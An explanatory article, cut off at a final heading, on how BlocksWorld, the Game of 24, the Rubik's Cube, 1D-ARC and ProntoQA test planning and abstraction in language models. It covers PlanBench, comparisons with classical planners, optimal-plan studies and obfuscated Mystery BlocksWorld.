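# BlocksWorld, Game of 24, Rubik's Cube, 1D-ARC and ProntoQA as tests of planning and abstraction in language models

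## What are these five tests, and what do planning and abstraction mean in them?

BlocksWorld, the Game of 24, the Rubik's Cube, 1D-ARC and ProntoQA are small puzzles that researchers use to test reasoning in large language models. In BlocksWorld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a required arrangement, which tests planning. In the Game of 24, it must combine four numbers into 24 with the basic arithmetic operations, which tests both search and arithmetic. In the Rubik's Cube task, it must find turns that restore a scrambled cube, which researchers usually classify as spatial reasoning. 1D-ARC is the test of abstraction: it shows rows of coloured cells before and after an unstated change, and the model must work out the change and apply it to a new row. ProntoQA tests deduction by giving the model rules such as "every cat is a carnivore" and a statement to prove or disprove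 from them. The model receives all five puzzles as text, including the cube, whose colours are written as lists of digits.

### The vocabulary of planning

In an example adapted from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the truck and the package both being in Paris. The *goal* is a condition that the last state must meet. Here the package must be in London, but the truck can be anywhere. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and its *effects* are the facts that it makes true or false. Loading the package requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer on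 the ground in Paris.

A *planning problem* consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is legal when it is taken and the final state meets the goal. "Load, drive to London, unload" is valid. "Drive, unload" is invalid because the truck is empty when it arrives. "Load, drive" is also invalid because, although both actions are legal, the package is still in the truck at the end. Driving to London and back before loading would give a valid plan of five actions. An *optimal plan* is a valid plan with the fewest possible actions, which is three in this case.

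Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a widely used set of planning tests for language models, write this in set notation. If a state *s* is the set of facts that hold, an action *a* is legal when all its preconditions belong to *s*, and the next state is

*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. For loading, del contains "package in Paris" and add contains "package in truck". Checking a plan means repeating this small calculation to the end. The same framework lets each action carry a cost, so that an optimal plan is the cheapest one; with equal costs that is again the shortest.

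A planning test can accept any valid plan or only an optimal one. In a sample problem from PlanBench, GPT-4's plan passed because it was valid, even though it moved a block unnecessarily and took six actions where the reference plan takes four.

### Planners and validators

People were writing programs to solve such problems long before language models existed, and the standard notation for the problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). As Corrêa and colleagues explain, a PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file adds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In BlocksWorld, for instance, the domain file defines an action for putting down a block. Its precondition is that the arm is holding the block, and its effects are that the block is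 on the table with nothing on top of it and the arm is empty. The definition uses a variable instead of naming a particular block, so the same domain file works for any number of tasks.

A *classical planner* is a conventional search program that reads the two files and looks for a plan. Studies of language models have usually used LAMA for comparison. The newer Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 International Planning Competition track in which any valid plan counts. These planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds.

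Language models lack the guarantees of these programs. A model may produce an illegal plan or fail to find a plan when one exists. Researchers therefore pass its answer to a *validator*, a program such as VAL that executes the plan step by step to check whether it is valid. PlanBench adds a translator that turns the PDDL into English for the model and the model's English back into PDDL for the validator. If the translator cannot extract a plan from the reply, the answer counts as wrong, so a model can occasionally fail because of the format of its reply.

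### Chain of thought, reasoning models and tree search

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and its immediate answer to a puzzle with many steps is often bad. The simplest remedy is *chain of thought*, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), which introduced ProntoQA, illustrates this with the sum 6/3 − 1. The model writes that 6/3 is 2, then that 2 − 1 is 1, and then gives the answer. In the original form, the prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate. A common extension, self-consistency, collects several chains and takes a majority vote on the answer.

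*Reasoning models* need no such examples. Early ones included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Their developers trained them, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought in which they check and revise their own work. Reinforcement learning here means that the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, usually given for a correct final answer.

In *tree search*, a separate program asks the model for several possible next steps, has it judge them, pursues the promising ones and returns to an earlier point when a line fails. The best-known version is Tree of Thoughts. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) ran it by having most of their models rate each option from 1 to 10 and keeping the best five, or the best ten on planning tasks, where each point allows more actions. Another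 version, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), also has the model predict the state each action would lead to, and concentrates the search on the lines that look best so far. A reasoning model abandons bad lines within its own text. In tree search the surrounding program manages this, so the score reflects both the model and the program.

### Four abilities under one word

"Reasoning" on these puzzles covers at least four abilities. *Tracking the state* means knowing, for example, where every block is after the fifth move. *Choosing among actions* means selecting a move when many are legal but few lead to the goal. *Applying known rules* means taking a single step correctly, such as concluding from "Fae is a cat" and "cats are carnivores" that Fae is a carnivore. *Inferring an unknown rule* means discovering the kind of rule that the model is given in the other puzzles.

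PlanBench already separates some of these abilities. Valmeekam and colleagues count only two of its eight kinds of test, finding a valid plan and finding an optimal one, as planning proper. Another gives the model a finished plan and tests whether it can predict the result of carrying it out, which requires tracking the state but not choosing actions. Saparov and He make a similar distinction within deduction. "Fae is a carnivore" and "carnivores are mammals" imply that Fae is a mammal, but that step doesn't help if the question is whether Fae eats plants. They use the term *proof planning* for choosing the useful step from several correct ones. They also point out that early failures on BlocksWorld were hard to interpret, because a model might have reasoned badly or might have lost track of the blocks. The same problem arises with any puzzle that tests several abilities together and reports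 a single score.

Abstraction in 1D-ARC means finding what the examples have in common and ignoring the rest. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of puzzle generators, includes a problem of this type in which three rows of digits each reappear with their contents moved three places to the left. The digits differ from row to row and don't affect the rule, which the model has to infer from the examples.

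| Puzzle | Track the state | Choose among actions | Infer an unknown rule | Apply known rules | How a program checks the answer | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | yes | yes | no | yes | executes the plan | near 0%, except on very short plans |
| Game of 24 | yes (numbers left) | yes | no | yes | evaluates the arithmetic and checks that each number appears once | near 0% |
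| Rubik's Cube | yes | yes | no | yes | applies the turns to a simulated cube | near 0% |
| 1D-ARC | little | depends on the set-up | yes | yes, once found | compares the row with the correct one | near 0% |
| ProntoQA | little (latest conclusion) | yes | no | yes | compares true or false, and sometimes every proof step | 50% for true or false, near 0% for the proof |

In the last column, ProntoQA's figure is 50% because the generator poses the true conclusion or its negation with equal probability. In the Game of 24, there are 3,888 ways to combine four numbers two at a time, counting order, and usually only a small share of them give 24. A cube with nine possible turns allows 6,561 sequences of four turns. The success rate from guessing varies most in BlocksWorld. With three blocks on the table and the goal of putting one particular block on another, picking legal moves at random would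 succeed within two actions one time in nine, and more often if the test allowed several attempts.

### Why puzzles at all

Real planning tasks, such as organising a trip, make poor tests of planning because a model that has read thousands of itineraries can produce a sensible one from memory. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because they could not tell planning from recall on common-sense tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of reasoning models, gives four reasons for using puzzles. The experimenter controls the difficulty, the solver needs only the rules provided, a simulator can check every move, and the test problems or close copies of them are less likely to be in the model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

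*RLVE* (2025), a paper on training models with such problems, breaks the idea into three components: a question template, a program that generates instances and a program that verifies answers. A difficulty setting controls the generator, so instances can vary widely in size. PlanBench's BlocksWorld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions, while Corrêa and colleagues generated new ones with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

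Stojanovski and colleagues offer over a hundred generators of this kind, including versions of the Game of 24, the Rubik's Cube and 1D-ARC, each with an easy and a hard setting. The easy Rubik's Cube has three squares along each edge and is scrambled with 3 to 10 turns. The hard one has five squares along each edge and 25 to 50 turns, which is clearly harder. For the Game of 24, the hard setting only narrows the range of numbers from 1–10 to 1–6, and it is not obvious why that would make the puzzle harder. Difficulty settings are guesses about what makes a problem hard for a model, so they need to be checked against results.

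Exact checking also has the drawback of giving no partial credit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that on the Rubik's Cube, one invalid symbol or one wrong update of the state ruins the whole solution. A model that makes its only mistake on the last turn therefore scores zero, the same as one that wrote nonsense. A newly generated problem may also still be familiar to a model. The generator can produce a scramble that no one has seen before, but the internet has plenty of advice on solving cubes, and developers now use generators like these to train models as well as to test them.

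### How the five came together

The five puzzles come from earlier work by several groups and were not designed as a set. The Game of 24, for example, came from the research behind Tree of Thoughts. *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California San Diego, uses all five, plus a collection of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, to test a training method meant to produce varied solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the single best-rewarded solution, whereas this method trains it to produce each line of reasoning with a probability proportional to its reward, so that it finds several good solutions. The method needs problems that break into states and actions, with an end point that earns a reward, and this probably explains the choice of puzzles better than any theory of what reasoning consists of.

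Adapting a puzzle to the method can change what it tests. In the version of 1D-ARC used here, the model picks a sequence of ready-made transformations, such as mirroring the row, instead of writing the new row directly. The partly transformed row serves as the state. This makes an abstraction test partly a planning problem. This version also covers only three kinds of rule: moving a bar by one cell, filling an enclosed gap and removing stray cells. The test sets are small, with 100 problems for the Game of 24, 183 for Rubik's Cube, 135 for 1D-ARC and 120 for ProntoQA. BlocksWorld has 15, 42 and 99 problems that need two, four and six actions, so a single problem in the two-action group changes that group's accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

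Parashar and colleagues at Texas A&M University released the Sys2Bench collection in February 2025 for a different purpose, to compare ways of using more computation to answer a question, including chain of thought and tree search, across seven models. It has eleven tasks in five categories and includes all of the five puzzles except 1D-ARC. The other seven are two sets of arithmetic and algebra problems, two sets of general-knowledge questions, packing items into bins, planning a trip and finding a time for a meeting.

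The two collections classify the puzzles differently. Yu and colleagues label BlocksWorld "embodied reasoning" and the Rubik's Cube spatial reasoning, while Sys2Bench classes both as planning. Their scores also measure different things. Sys2Bench reports accuracy on every test, but this means the accuracy of the final answer for the Game of 24, the plan for BlocksWorld and the cube, and the chain of reasoning for ProntoQA. Yu and colleagues report the final answer and the proof separately for ProntoQA, and they count a problem as solved if any one of several sampled answers is correct.

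## What does BlocksWorld measure, and how well do models do on it?

A BlocksWorld problem consists of a table, some blocks and a robot arm that can hold one block at a time. The solver gets the starting arrangement of the blocks and a goal, such as "A is on B and B is on C", and must list, in order, the actions that reach the goal. The arm has four kinds of action, and their rules depend on whether a block is *clear*, meaning that nothing is on top of it and the arm isn't holding it.

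| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up X | X is on the table; X is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the arm is empty |
| put-down X | the arm holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds X |
| stack X on Y | the arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds X; Y is clear |
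| unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the arm is empty |

The pick-up action only lifts blocks from the table, and unstack only lifts them off other blocks. Moving a block always takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. The table has room for every block, which makes the puzzle much easier than it looks.

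### A problem with three blocks

Suppose that C is on A, B stands on the table by itself, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Step | Action | Stacks afterwards, from the bottom up | In the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | A–C, B | nothing |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B | C |
| 2 | put down C | A, B, C | nothing |
| 3 | pick up B | A, C | B |
| 4 | stack B on C | A, C–B | nothing |
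| 5 | pick up A | C–B | A |
| 6 | stack A on B | C–B–A | nothing |

No plan can be shorter than six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A and B start on the table and must each end up on another block, and C has to move because it is sitting on A.

The goal has two parts, "A is on B" and "B is on C", and a solver that takes them one at a time has to undo some of its work. If it starts with "A is on B", it unstacks C, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. It then needs to move B onto C, but A is on top of B. The solver must take A off and put it down, move B onto C and then return A to B, for ten actions in all.

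Starting with "B is on C" takes only two actions, because B and C are both clear, but it leaves A under both blocks. The solver then has to remove B and C before it can build in the right order, so the total is also ten actions. If it instead puts A on B as soon as A is free, it has to undo that too and needs fourteen. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, and have used it since the 1970s to show why a planner cannot treat the parts of a goal separately.

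### PlanBench and the early scores

PlanBench has 600 BlocksWorld problems with three to five blocks. In the main test, Valmeekam and colleagues give the model the rules in plain English, one solved problem and a new problem. The blocks are named by colour, so a typical goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. The model writes one action per line, and VAL checks the plan.

In 2023 they ran all eight kinds of test on GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The test of whether a model recognises a reworded goal comes in three forms, so there are ten scores.

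| Test | What the model must do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | find any valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | find a cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | say whether a given plan works and, if not, why | 58.7% | 12.0% |
| Plan execution | give the state after a series of legal actions | 31.8% | 0.7% |
| Replanning | make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.2% | 6.7% |
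| Plan generalisation | extend a repeating pattern from an example plan | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Goal in a new order | solve the example problem again | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Full goal, then part of it | solve an easier form of the example problem | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Part of the goal, then all of it | solve a fuller form of the example problem | 58.0% | 60.5% |

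The high scores come from tests where the prompt already contains most or all of the answer. Even when only the order of the goals changed, so that copying the example plan would have solved the problem, GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the time.

The plan execution score is more informative. GPT-4 correctly predicted where the blocks would end up in only 31.8% of cases. A model that loses track of the blocks this often will write bad plans even if it chooses moves well, so the 34.3% for plan generation is a poor measure of its ability to choose moves.

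Valmeekam and colleagues also rescored GPT-4's plans under looser rules to see whether they failed only on technicalities. These rules ignored all preconditions and all the facts that an action makes false, so a plan passed if each part of the goal was true at the start or made true by some action in the plan. Many plans still failed because they left out at least one step that the goal required.

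*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), from the same group, reports scores on the 600 problems for ten ordinary language models and for OpenAI's first reasoning models ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). The best ordinary model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. These scores come from English prompts, because the group had found that ordinary models did worse when the problem was in PDDL. Including a solved example in the prompt did not always help. LLaMA solved 376 problems without one and 284 with one.

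OpenAI's o1-preview then solved 587 of the 600 problems (97.8%) with no example in the prompt. The smaller o1-mini solved 56.6%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem. Running o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 23.6% on 110 new, larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. It also did much worse when Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the names in the problem or set an impossible goal. OpenAI's settings may have caused part of the drop, since the researchers saw signs that the early version had a cap on the length of its reasoning.

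o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 problems, which left little room to measure further improvement. The problems had also been public since 2022, long enough to get into training data. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves treat a score on this fixed set as an upper bound on ability. Researchers still use the set. In September 2026, *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* used o1-preview's score as the baseline to beat and reported solving 596 problems with a system that combines neural networks with logical rules.

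### Larger problems and stronger planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test of 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of planning problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The BlocksWorld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. The models received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a short checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each task and no tools, so they could not write and run a search program.

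The models in the first version of the paper, from November 2025, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 performed about as well as the planner LAMA. The 2026 revision adds Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which do better.

| System | BlocksWorld (of 45) | All eight kinds (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 161 |
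| GPT-5 | 21 | 205 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 233 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 245 |
| LAMA (planner) | 28 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 26 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 29 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks in total, and Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner, solved 234. On BlocksWorld alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. That gap is small when each model has a single attempt, and the older Gemini 3 Pro solved one more BlocksWorld task than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trend across model generations is much clearer than the ranking at the top, as GPT-4.1 solved three of the 45 tasks and GPT-5 solved 21.

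The overall lead also depends on the mix of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu across two kinds of problem combined, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting spanners and tightening nuts with them). Both involve a lot of repetition. Across the other six kinds, it solved 25 fewer tasks than the planner. Its worst result was 16 tasks to the planner's 31 on Rovers (dividing work among several planetary vehicles).

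Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues report that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when the models solve as many tasks. If a problem is already written in PDDL, a planner is still the sensible choice.

Corrêa and colleagues report that the language models produced several valid plans of more than 200 actions, and that GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 actions for a problem about running a lift. The largest BlocksWorld task in the set has 477 blocks, and the longest BlocksWorld plan they list, at 1,194 actions, came from the planner LAMA. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 477 blocks and the 1,194 actions as language model achievements, which overstates what the models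 did.

Published scores also lag behind model releases by some months. The newest model in any of these BlocksWorld comparisons is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) still included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite among its four models.

### A recipe that always works

Anyone can solve a BlocksWorld problem without searching by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works because the table has unlimited room. At most *n* − 1 of *n* blocks start on top of another block, at most *n* − 1 have to end there, and each move takes two actions, so the plan never exceeds 4(*n* − 1) actions. The limit is 16 actions for five blocks, which is also the length of the longest optimal plans in PlanBench, and 1,904 for 477 blocks.

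The recipe even produces the optimal plan for the three-block problem above. The solver only has to move C to the table and then build from the bottom up, putting B on C and then A on B. A solver that has learned only this recipe can therefore solve the textbook example of conflicting subgoals.

When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on BlocksWorld, they found that it often followed this recipe. The plans are valid, and it is reasonable to choose a method that is sure to work, but a valid plan is then weak evidence of search. The recipe also changes what the comparison with Scorpion Maidu means. The planner is a general program whose only information about blocks comes from the PDDL files, and with 477 blocks there are more than 450,000 different ways to stack or unstack one block. A model, however, has probably been trained on many descriptions of the recipe. A program of a few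 lines could follow it and solve all 45 tasks almost instantly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless failed 11 of them. If it has a method that always works, it probably makes mistakes in carrying it out. The PDDL file lists each block's position as a separate fact, in no useful order. The model has to work out the towers from hundreds of these facts and then write hundreds of actions without a mistake. Scores on large BlocksWorld problems therefore largely measure how well a model keeps track of the state.

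Asking for the shortest plan makes the test stricter. Suppose A is on B, C stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on C. Moving A directly takes two actions, but the recipe takes four because it puts A on the table first. If the goal fixes the place of every block and the solver leaves alone any block already in its correct place, the recipe takes at most twice as many actions as necessary, since every other block has to move at least once and the recipe moves it at most twice. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast on every large problem.

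### Do models find the shortest plan?

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in April 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro. Their prompt contained the PDDL rules, one example with an optimal plan, and the problem. They made the problems larger in four ways, and for each they also ran LAMA with a 60-second limit. A "goal block" here is one that the goal mentions, usually because it belongs in the new tower.

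| Series | What grows | Problems | Gemini: valid | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | the height of 12 towers, from 8 blocks to about 1,000, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | the number of towers, from 4 to over 200, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | the number of towers, from 2 to 100, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
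| Grand Challenge | the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

No program has to search for the optimum in these problems, because the researchers arranged the blocks so that a formula gives it. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum runs over all the goal blocks. Each block in the way costs two actions, to lift it and put it on the table. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and each of the others costs two more actions to move into place.

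The smallest Grand Challenge problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found a plan of that length. The same formula doesn't work for High Towers, because it gives only even numbers and the optimal lengths listed there are all odd, presumably because the task ends with the goal block in the arm. Interleaved Harvest needs a slightly different formula.

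Bohnet and colleagues write in their abstract that models follow the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", a claim about the plans that worked. They also report that Gemini solved 21% of the Harvest problems optimally, but that figure is 9 out of all 43 problems, including 29 for which Gemini found no valid plan. In High Towers and the Grand Challenge, every valid plan was also optimal, including some with over 500 actions.

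Five of the 14 valid Harvest plans were longer than necessary, including one that took 456 actions where 268 would have been enough, although Bohnet and colleagues write that successful Harvest plans stay strictly at the optimum. They also report a success rate of about 58% for Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, but the counts in their appendix come to 33% and 36%.

The 21% can mislead in the other direction, because it depends on how large the problems get. Gemini solved the five easiest Harvest problems, with up to 24 towers, optimally, but the series goes on to more than 200 towers. If the series had stopped earlier, the same model would have scored much higher. The size at which failures begin is more useful than the percentage. In the Grand Challenge, Gemini solved the first 15 problems optimally, with plans of up to 422 actions, but only one of the remaining 18.

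Bohnet and colleagues' tables show a less abrupt change at that point than the jump from perfect plans to complete failure that they describe. In five of the 17 Grand Challenge failures, and at least ten in High Towers, Gemini wrote a plan with exactly the optimal number of actions. A plan of 502 actions that has the right length but fails the check may well contain a single wrong block. Elsewhere, performance did collapse, as in one Harvest answer that had 16 actions when the problem needed 1,614.

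The comparison with planners also calls for some caution, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, against the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. LAMA solved few of the problems in that time. The other planner combines A\*, a search method that guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes, with LM-Cut, a way of estimating the remaining distance. Bohnet and colleagues write that it failed on every problem, although their appendix lists one success, on a High Towers problem that needs five actions. The results don't show much about what either planner could do with more time. Gemini also wasn't always more efficient than LAMA. On the Interleaved Harvest problems with eight and ten towers, LAMA found optimal plans and Gemini used 26 extra actions each time.

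### The same problem as a graph

BlocksWorld is so well known that Gemini might have memorized how to solve it. Bohnet and colleagues therefore rewrote the problems as puzzles about a graph (a set of points with arrows between them), keeping the logic the same but removing any mention of blocks, stacking or a table. The table becomes a root point, each tower becomes a chain of points leading away from it, and the arm becomes a "transfer" point that can hold one item. The four actions become operations such as detaching the last point of a chain and attaching it to the root.

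Gemini did almost as well on this version. It solved 14 Grand Challenge problems and 14 High Towers problems optimally, compared with 16 and 13 in the original wording. In Harvest it found 13 valid plans, but only five were optimal. It began failing on smaller problems, including the 22-action one described above, but it also solved some of the largest. It solved the hardest Grand Challenge problem, which takes 1,284 actions, as a graph but not as BlocksWorld. This is good evidence that Gemini does not need the familiar words. It could still have recognised the structure, or worked out from the rules alone that whatever is at the end of a chain has to come off first.

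Gemini's use of computation also suggests a routine. By Google's count, the model wrote about 47 tokens, or pieces of text, while reasoning for each action in the shortest plan on the problems it solved, whether the plan was short or long. A search through alternatives would normally need more work per action as the number of alternatives grew. In a summary of its reasoning on the 50-block problem, Gemini started from block 3, traced the blocks above it one by one, did the same for block 16, and then wrote out the moves. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence of a step-by-step procedure, though they leave open whether the model also has some internal map of the towers that helps it find the right one.

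In High Towers, Harvest and the Grand Challenge, a solver can produce an optimal plan by moving only the blocks that are in the way onto the table, then building. The formula for the length of the shortest plan is the number of moves this procedure takes. The researchers had placed the goal blocks so that no shorter plan exists. Gemini's optimal plans are impressive for their length and accuracy, but they don't show that it compared one plan with another.

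Interleaved Harvest is the exception. Two goal blocks share each tower, and an efficient solver moves the upper one straight to the new tower while clearing the way to the lower one. Putting it on the table first wastes two actions. Only five of Gemini's 18 valid plans were optimal, and the other 13 were between 20% and 46% too long. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini falls back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. But it found optimal plans for 28 and 72 towers, with 308 and 788 actions, so it can use the better method and does so only some of the time.

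## What happens when the words in BlocksWorld lose their meaning?

Words such as "stack", "clear" and "on the table" reveal most of the rules of BlocksWorld before the instructions explain them. The graph version that Gemini 3 Pro solved replaced these words with points and arrows, which are also familiar. *Mystery BlocksWorld*, part of PlanBench, keeps exactly the same states, actions and plans as BlocksWorld but uses names that have nothing to do with what they stand for.

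The best-known version replaces the usual terms with misleading English words. The actions pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". "Province C" means that block C is clear, "planet C" means that it is on the table, and "pain C" means that the arm is holding it. "Harmony" means that the arm is empty, and "C craves A" means that C is on A. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits instead. Researchers call both kinds of renaming *obfuscation*.

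The shortest plan for the three-block problem in the previous section starts by taking C off A and putting it on the table. With the names from the prompts that Valmeekam and colleagues used for o1-preview in 2024, those two steps look like this:

| | Ordinary | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for step 1 | C is on A; C is clear; the arm is empty | C craves A; province C; harmony | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn C A; tv30k33pzoulq16w C; cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
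| Step 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | wio5amhq7814n006 C A |
| Now true | the arm holds C; A is clear | pain C; province A | a46zhwykn6jvbabk C; tv30k33pzoulq16w A |
| Step 2 | put down C | succumb C | kip9uw781pv62umn C |

The prompt lists the preconditions and effects of every action in the same terms, so a patient reader could solve the problem without realising that the rules describe blocks.

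### What a lower score can prove

A classical planner does equally well on all three versions because it never uses the meaning of a name. Suppose that σ is a renaming that gives every name its own replacement. If action *a* turns state *s* into *s′*, then

σ(*s′*) = (σ(*s*) − σ(del(*a*))) ∪ σ(add(*a*)),

so the renamed action turns the renamed state into the renamed result. Repeating this for each step shows that a plan is valid in BlocksWorld exactly when its translation is valid in Mystery BlocksWorld. The shortest plans also have the same length.

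In 1998, the planning researcher Drew McDermott put disguised problems into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs could handle any problem, not only those their developers had prepared for. Valmeekam and colleagues included disguised problems in PlanBench to test whether language models could plan from the rules alone, without the common-sense knowledge that models already have and can connect to a problem through ordinary names.

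If a model's score falls when only the names change, its performance depends on the names. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) went further in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, arguing that the models' occasional successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect real reasoning.

That conclusion needs more support, because disguising the words does more than remove their helpful meaning. Misleading words bring their own associations. Google's safety system rated the Mystery prompts as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain", and blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering them. Random strings avoid this problem but are long and hard to copy.

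### The early scores

The first results were so low that these details hardly seemed to matter. The table shows how many of PlanBench's 600 problems each model solved with the prompt in English.

| Model and prompt | Ordinary | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | not reported |
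| o1-mini (2024), no example | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview (2024), no example | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The other ordinary models tested in 2024 also solved fewer than 5% of the Mystery problems. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best of them on plain BlocksWorld, solved five Mystery problems without an example and 21 with one.

Two further experiments in the 2023 paper suggest that GPT-4's errors were more than small slips. In the first, the researchers passed its plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. On ordinary BlocksWorld, GPT-4's drafts cut the average number of search steps from 15.8 to 8.9. On Mystery BlocksWorld, the drafts did not help, as LPG averaged 16.1 steps with them and 15.8 without. In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 feedback from the validator VAL on the errors in its plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had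 failed at first, but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained what the substituted words meant, for example that "harmony" means an empty hand and "feast" means lifting one block off another. The prompt also suggested translating the problem into blocks and the answer back. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems this way, even though it could translate well and solved about a third of the ordinary problems.

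OpenAI's reasoning models were the first to make real progress. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names. The researchers then made up new random names in case the misleading ones had been in the training data, and the score fell to 37.3%. They also changed the prompt format, so the new names may not account for the whole drop. The average time per problem rose from 40 seconds with ordinary names to 83 with misleading ones and 111 with random ones. With random names, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it never did on ordinary BlocksWorld.

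The effect also occurs outside BlocksWorld. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) also tested o1-preview on 200 problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. The model solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

The near-zero scores of ordinary models also depended partly on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22.3% of the Mystery problems when given worked examples. The model was then made to check its own plan action by action, decide by a vote of five checks whether the plan was correct, and try again if not. This raised its score to 37.8%, about what o1-preview had scored on random names without examples. Gemini still did much better on ordinary BlocksWorld, where the same method raised its score from 49.8% to 89.3%.

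### Newer models on larger problems

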